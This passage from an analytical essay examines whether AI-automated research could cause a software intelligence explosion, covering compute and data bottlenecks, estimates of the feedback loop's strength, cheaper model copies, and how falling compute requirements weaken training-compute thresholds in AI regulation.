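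AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That suggests their work depends only mildly on experiments, but the estimate is a guess about a moderate change, so it is weak evidence about a company whose research workforce has grown 900-fold.

### Gains that need larger training runs

Training compute is a second bottleneck. If most past gains came from methods whose benefit grows with scale, improving methods on fixed hardware may achieve much less than the historical record implies. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until developers get more compute.

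Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks earlier estimates of r contain two errors, one that makes r too low and one that makes it too high. Many assume software improves threefold a year, but Ho estimates tenfold, which would roughly double r. The same estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. Ho leans towards thinking bottlenecks are strong, and he puts the chance of 5 orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at something like 15%. Davidson and Houlden's median case implies 4.4 to 5.3 orders of magnitude in the first year, depending on the conversion, so Ho considers their typical outcome unlikely.

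Researchers may have found methods that work at large scales because they kept getting larger machines. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on what they have. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale. Ho suggests that AI systems might drive an explosion in AI progress just by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. Both arguments are plausible, but neither has been tested, and there is little record of large gains at constant compute.

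Even when compute is sufficient, one part of the process that is hard to improve can hold back the rest. Suppose half the cost of training is for arithmetic that AI can make more efficient, and the other half is for something it can't improve. Making the arithmetic 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and then stalls. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones.

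### Data from outside the data centre

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce systems that are superhuman at everything. Models get good at what they can practise. Programming leaves a full record in text, and a computer can check much of it. For most other work, the available text describes the work or gives advice about it but doesn't record it. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

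Reed thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Simulation wouldn't help either, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether success in a simulated negotiation carries over to a real one. Even in programming, automatic tests are imperfect. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. Customers and voters also reveal what they want only through their reactions, so models would have to learn it through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

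Reed's argument is fairly persuasive about politics or running a company, but it does little to weaken the case for the feedback loop. AI research happens on computers, and an AI company has all the code, experiments and results it needs to practise it. The loop could therefore raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude while abilities elsewhere lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy.

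A learner as efficient as a person would also need much less real-world data than current models do. People become competent at most jobs after a few years of practice, and many copies of an AI could practise at once and share what they learn. Reed objects that automated researchers couldn't develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That may be true, but it's hard to know how wide that range would have to be.

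### How strong the loop is now

By autumn 2026, researchers had enough data for a first attempt at measuring the loop. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into three steps. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. The loop sustains itself only if one more point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort, since 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

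Staff at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between early 2025, when the measured benefit was close to zero, and the latest model in the comparison. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which means each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%. Each round of improvement is therefore smaller than the last, and the loop fades out. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If productivity only doubled, the gain is 4% per point.

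However, the threshold of 15% depends on software improving threefold a year. If software improves tenfold a year while research inputs still triple, research is about twice as productive as assumed and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Past software progress is uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion.

The loop is also getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, two of the team at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

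Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to an even chance. The paper separates two things that Davidson and Houlden combine in r: how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it has already mastered, and the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace a brilliant one, and an AI that can do every task is of limited use without enough compute to run it on all of them.

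Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs when both exceed 1, as they do in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where that rate is slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest. The model has no upper limit on software and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high for a long explosion on fixed hardware.

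### Cheaper copies and faster followers

The room downward has effects that don't depend on any explosion. The largest would be on capabilities that are safe only because few developers can afford to train a model that has them. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. With Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, the requirement would fall as follows:

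| Fall in compute needed | Training compute | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 chips for a year |
| 2 OOMs | 10^24 FLOP | 80 chips for a year |
| 4 OOMs | 10^22 FLOP | 1 chip for about 10 months |
| 6 OOMs | 10^20 FLOP | 1 chip for 3 days |

Once the compute requirement falls by 2 OOMs, a small company could afford the model, and after 4 OOMs, a determined individual could. Nobody knows whether the requirement can fall that far. The estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs doesn't settle the question, because it is an estimate of how much more capability the same compute could yield.

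The Chinchilla law implies that a 100-fold fall in training compute also cuts the compute needed to run the model by a factor of 10 to 100, so its owner can run correspondingly more copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, a roughly tenfold fall each year. They attribute most of the fall to software, but it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

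Followers catch up faster for the same reason. If a leading company uses 100 times as much compute as a rival, better software alone lets the rival match the leader's current model in about four years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or two years if it improves tenfold. If the rival's compute also grows fourfold a year, it catches up to that model in 15 to 22 months. Distillation can shorten this further. The leader uses the same improvements to move ahead, so the rival reaches old capabilities sooner but may not narrow the gap at the frontier.

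This calculation assumes that the rival has access to the new methods. A company that automated its research and kept the results secret could gain several OOMs while everyone else continued at the usual pace. Developers who already have a lot of compute also benefit more from savings that appear only at large scale.

### Rules based on training compute

Many proposals for regulating AI use training compute to decide which models need safety tests, because compute is easy to measure and only a few companies have enough of it. These rules weaken as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have a capability it wants to control. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer can reach the same capability with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. If it falls tenfold each year,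 10^24 FLOP is enough. The rule would cover neither model, though both would be just as dangerous. Compute counted under the rule would fall even further below the threshold if the developer distilled the model from a larger one and only the smaller model's training counted.

The government can lower the threshold every year, but a lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Yearly revisions would be too slow during a software explosion, because at eight times the recent pace, the compute needed for a given capability could fall tenfold in about ten weeks. Eth and Davidson therefore want governments to monitor companies' research progress and test the most powerful models they use internally. Reed suspects the focus on internal use is misplaced, because broad capabilities would still require visible deployment in the economy.

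Compute thresholds would remain useful for finding the most capable models, since frontier developers have every reason to use both the best software and the most compute. How long thresholds can also contain older capabilities depends on how far the compute needed to reproduce those capabilities can fall. If it can fall by only 2 orders of magnitude, a government could lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, leave it there, and have some hope of enforcing it. If it can fall by 6, the threshold would eventually have to drop to 10^20 FLOP, which would cover anyone who can use a single chip for three days.
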